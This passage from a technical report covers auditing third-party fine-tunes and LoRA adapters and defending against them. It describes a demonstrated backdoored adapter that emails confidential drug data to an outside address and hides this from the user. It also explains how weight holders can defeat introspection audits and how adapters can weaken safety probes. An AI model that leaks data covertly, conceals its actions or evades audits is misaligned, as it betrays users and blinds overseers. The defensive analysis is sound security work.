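A hub could still use reports that are often wrong, as long as someone checks them. Suppose a report says that a fine-tune adds malicious links to web pages. A reviewer can have the fine-tune and its base model generate twenty pages each, then compare the links. Without the report, the reviewer would have had little reason to choose that test from thousands of others.

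If the behaviour has a trigger, this check may find nothing even when the report is right. The report would still help, because a reviewer who suspects malicious links could write a test that counts them in the model's output, then try the candidate triggers from Microsoft's scanner.

Questioning each model takes little compute. Asking 50 questions of each of 200 new Qwen derivatives a day would produce 10,000 short answers. But each base model needs its own reporting adapter, and training 520 fine-tunes of a 14-billion-weight model for that purpose would take about 310 hours on one GPU, if each took twice the 18 minutes estimated earlier for a model half that size. That is affordable for popular base models, and Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters and fine-tunes.

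To deal with invented reports, the hub could run the tool on a random sample of its models, as with the statistical detectors, and record how often each kind of claim appears. Reviewers should then spend their time on claims that are rare and don't fit the model card, and give little attention to a claim that appears for one model in six. The hub should keep a claim off the model's public page until someone has reproduced the behaviour, because it could damage an honest publisher.

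The evidence doesn't support Boëlle and colleagues' suggestion that such a tool could certify fine-tunes, perhaps while the tool's owner keeps it private. The introspection adapter did well on AuditBench, but it never named the right behaviour for six of the 56 models. Merrill and Medley (2026) found in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* that someone who controls a model's weights can defeat introspection adapters. On a hub, that person is the publisher, so an adapter's report that mentions nothing harmful shouldn't count in a model's favour.

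Honest publishers have no reason to evade the tool, and they have the training data, which Kutsyk and Zieliński's method uses. They measure how a fine-tune's activations on its own training prompts differ from those on ordinary prompts, then train a small reporting adapter that keeps this difference active while the model describes itself. The method detected the hidden behaviour in all seven fine-tunes that had one, and produced about half as many invented reports as the introspection adapter. It also reported broad misalignment that was not obvious from the data, so publishers could use it to check for emergent misalignment before release.

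## Accepting a third-party adapter into a company's system

A company that wants to use an adapter from a hub usually has neither the publisher's training data nor the hundreds of test fine-tunes needed to build a detector. But it knows what work the adapter will do, which documents it will read and which tools it will control. That knowledge would have been enough to expose the poisoned adapter demonstrated in *LoRA backdoor threat*, which the software company Red Hat published in September 2026.

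### The mock pharmaceutical assistant

The demonstration repeats an experiment from *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026). A drug company's research assistant runs on a Qwen model with half a billion weights and can send emails and save notes. Someone adds a 35 MB adapter that is supposed to teach it the laboratory's vocabulary. The adapter also contains a backdoor triggered by the topic of confidential drug research rather than by a fixed phrase.

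Red Hat tested the model on four prompts, with and without the adapter. One asked it to email a colleague, one was a public pharmacology question, and two contained confidential research data. The base model leaked nothing. With the adapter, the model handled the first two prompts normally. For each of the two confidential prompts, it emailed the data to an outside address, then replied to the user without mentioning the email. The only signs of the leak were the tool call and a block of reasoning that the chat window hides.

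The model and adapter were real, and the model did generate those tool calls, but the email tool only wrote to a local file, and the compounds and addresses were invented. Four prompts are also too few to show how reliably the backdoor works.

Red Hat sells the platform it recommends as a defence, and it shows no test of the platform's protections against the adapter. Kaplan's company, Origin, sells a monitoring product. Red Hat's claim that analysing an adapter file reveals nothing about the adapter's behaviour is also too strong, since several of the weight-based methods described earlier do reveal something.

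### Whether to use an outside adapter

ASD's ACSC (2025), Australia's national cyber security centre, published guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. It advises organisations to choose reputable providers and treat everything from the web as untrusted.

The company may not need an outside adapter. A better prompt might be enough, or the company could train its own adapter. Red Hat's took about six minutes to train on a desktop graphics card, so cost is rarely the obstacle if the company has a few hundred good examples. Either option avoids any fault an outside publisher could have introduced, whether malicious code, a backdoor or accidental misalignment. The company's own data could still cause emergent misalignment, and the base model could be compromised. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an altered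 model that included an advertising phrase in 0.3% of its answers before a user's own fine-tuning and in up to 65.3% afterwards. The company should therefore get the base model from its original developer and test it again after training.

Whether to accept an adapter also depends on the task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), by six agencies from five countries, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. An assistant that handles unpublished drug data and can email anyone would not meet that standard, whichever adapter it used.

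### Fixing the version

A program that requests a model from Hugging Face by name alone gets whatever version is current. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, a December 2025 paper on common programming mistakes, warns that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind such a name can change without notice. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) describes the remedy, a "revision" setting that specifies which version to download. The safest value is a full commit hash, because a branch name such as "main" points to a new commit after every upload.

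Red Hat recommends keeping the adapter in private storage, identifying it by its SHA-256 hash, and never fetching it from a public hub when the system starts. The same precautions make sense for the base model, the tokenizer and the chat template.

Pinning protects against changes after the company's review. The evidence for pinning comes from real cases, including the templates that Mir2k replaced days after uploading its models and the deleted account names that researchers were able to register. If the publisher signs the adapter, the company should also verify the signature when it first chooses a version. As ASD's ACSC notes, pinning does not protect against a file that was already bad when it was published. Red Hat's poisoned adapter, for example, would have matched its recorded hash.

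The server must also be unable to load any adapter that hasn't been approved. vLLM has a setting, off by default, that lets anyone who can reach a running server add an adapter to it. Its developers warn that the setting is only for local development, but Red Hat says it is sometimes copied into production systems. With the setting on, an attacker could load an adapter, use it and unload it in three requests, leaving almost no trace. Leaving the setting off and loading approved adapters at startup prevents this.

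### Recording it in an AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and ASD's ACSC advises organisations to require one from suppliers and keep it up to date. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements. For an adapter, the most useful are:

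- the producer, version and hash
- the base model from which it was fine-tuned
- the origin of the training data, including how any synthetic data was made
- a link to a database of known vulnerabilities

The list also covers the whole system, so the company can record the adapter together with the base model and the software that runs them. Separate guidance on ordinary SBOMs, also updated in 2026, applies to AI software too, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

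A bill of materials helps a company find every system that uses a file after someone reports the file as bad, but it doesn't detect or block corruption. The case for it is sensible but rests more on reasoning than on measurements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself calls an AI bill of materials insufficient unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. That connection will often be missing for adapters, because a hobbyist publisher is unlikely to maintain a list of vulnerabilities.

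The record can also be wrong if the company copies it from the model card. When Aharon and colleagues chose four public adapters for a Mistral model, two failed their checks on the base model and the size of the correction. The company should confirm the base model for itself and write "unknown" for any entry it can't fill in.

### Testing the combination

An adapter's effect depends on the exact base model, any compression, the template, the system prompt, the tools and any other adapters. The publisher's test results may therefore be weak evidence of how the adapter will behave in the company's system.

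Combining adapters can damage a model even without an attacker. Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters that had passed their checks into a Llama model with eight billion weights. With simple merging, the model's score fell by 10.5 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 18.3 on a programming test. A different method that added the adapters at half strength avoided most of the loss. Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters that are harmless separately can together make a model comply with harmful requests. A company only has to test the combinations it will run, not all 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that twenty adapters can form.

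An adapter can also make the company's safety monitor less reliable. Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag harmful prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) took probes calibrated on a base model and tested them after LoRA training had changed the model. The false-positive rate exceeded its target by the largest factor after 25 training steps, the shortest training tested. Adapters trained on safety data disrupted the probe more than one trained on general instructions. A company that uses such a monitor should recalibrate it with the adapter in place.

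The main test is to run the same prompts through the base model with and without the adapter, using dummy tools that record requests without carrying them out. Red Hat suggests including prompts that should lead to no tool call, text that looks confidential, and canaries, which are invented secrets that reveal a leak if they turn up in a tool call. The tester has to compare the tool calls as well as the replies, because the replies in the demonstration looked ordinary.

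An attacker who wants the company's data needs a trigger that comes up in the company's work, so its own prompts are useful for testing the adapter. If 1% of real prompts set off the backdoor, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Red Hat needed only two prompts, but it already knew the trigger. Testing with ordinary prompts won't reveal a secret phrase that the attacker will supply later, perhaps in an email that the assistant reads. A tool such as Microsoft's scanner has a better chance of finding it.

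The comparison should also include general questions and harmful requests, to look for broad misalignment. If the adapter has weakened the model's safeguards, *CSULoRA* (2026) describes a way to correct the adapter without retraining. The corrected adapter is a new file with a new hash, so the company would have to test it again. ASD's ACSC recommends repeating tests throughout a model's life, and a change to any part of the combination is a good reason to repeat them.

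### Limits on tools and data

A language model sends an email by writing a request, which the application's email tool carries out or refuses. If the tool in the demonstration had accepted only company addresses, or had required human approval for any others, the leak would have failed. Either limit would also work against a poisoned template, a misaligned fine-tune or a prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on why the model made the request. In their guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, restricting it to approved tools, and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions.

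Ordinary software has long relied on access limits, but they have to be in the right place. Red Hat says its platform would block the outgoing email at the network level, but the network rule it publishes controls only which programs can contact the model server. The email would leave from the application that runs the tools, probably through the company's own mail server along with legitimate messages, so the surest place to check the recipient is the email tool. A web search tool needs similar care because a search query can carry confidential data out of the company.

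Kaplan compares this attack with the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for combining private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out in one agent. Removing any one of the three normally makes theft much harder. But Kaplan points out that a backdoor in the weights needs no untrusted input. The company therefore has to restrict the agent's access to private data or its ways of sending data out.

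These limits help least when the harm is in the answer. They wouldn't stop an adapter from writing insecure code, or stop Lelle's poisoned detector from labeling an attack as harmless. Such uses need a separate check on the output, such as a code scanner or a second detector built on a different model.

### Logging

The agencies' guidance on agents also recommends readable logs of every tool call, stored where the agent can't change them. In the demonstration, a log would have shown an email to an address nobody had typed, just after a user asked for help with a document. Kaplan proposes watching for this kind of mismatch between what the user asked for and what the model did.

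The idea is reasonable, but one small model is weak evidence for it. Neither Kaplan nor Red Hat reports a false-alarm rate, and many mismatches will be harmless because real assistants often look up addresses that users haven't typed. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be long and repetitive, and that a compromised agent's actions can look legitimate because they come from a trusted account.

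Logs can reveal a backdoor only after it has acted, when it may already have sent its first email. They are still the best way to find out how much it did, provided each entry records the hash of the adapter in use as well as the tool call. Broad misalignment may not produce a suspicious tool call, so someone has to read a sample of the answers to detect it.

### Withdrawal

If a hub removes a bad adapter, the company's private copy keeps working and the company gets no alert, so someone has to check the hub and security advisories regularly for the adapters listed in the bill of materials.

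The guidance on agents recommends being able to return to a known good version. This is easy if the company has kept the adapter separate from the base model. Red Hat unloaded the adapter from a running server, which left only the base model. If the company has merged the two, it needs a stored copy of the original base. It should also find out in advance whether the assistant is still useful without the adapter, since staff may otherwise be reluctant to remove the adapter. Removing it works against any fault in the adapter, even one that nobody has yet explained.

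Removing the adapter doesn't undo what it has already done. The company would need to search its logs back to the day it first loaded the adapter, and replace any passwords or keys that the assistant could read. It should also look for models trained on the assistant's answers, because subliminal learning could have passed on the adapter's faults. The bill of materials will identify those models only if someone recorded where their training data came from. One isolated copy of the adapter is worth keeping so that the company can test it if anyone publishes the trigger.
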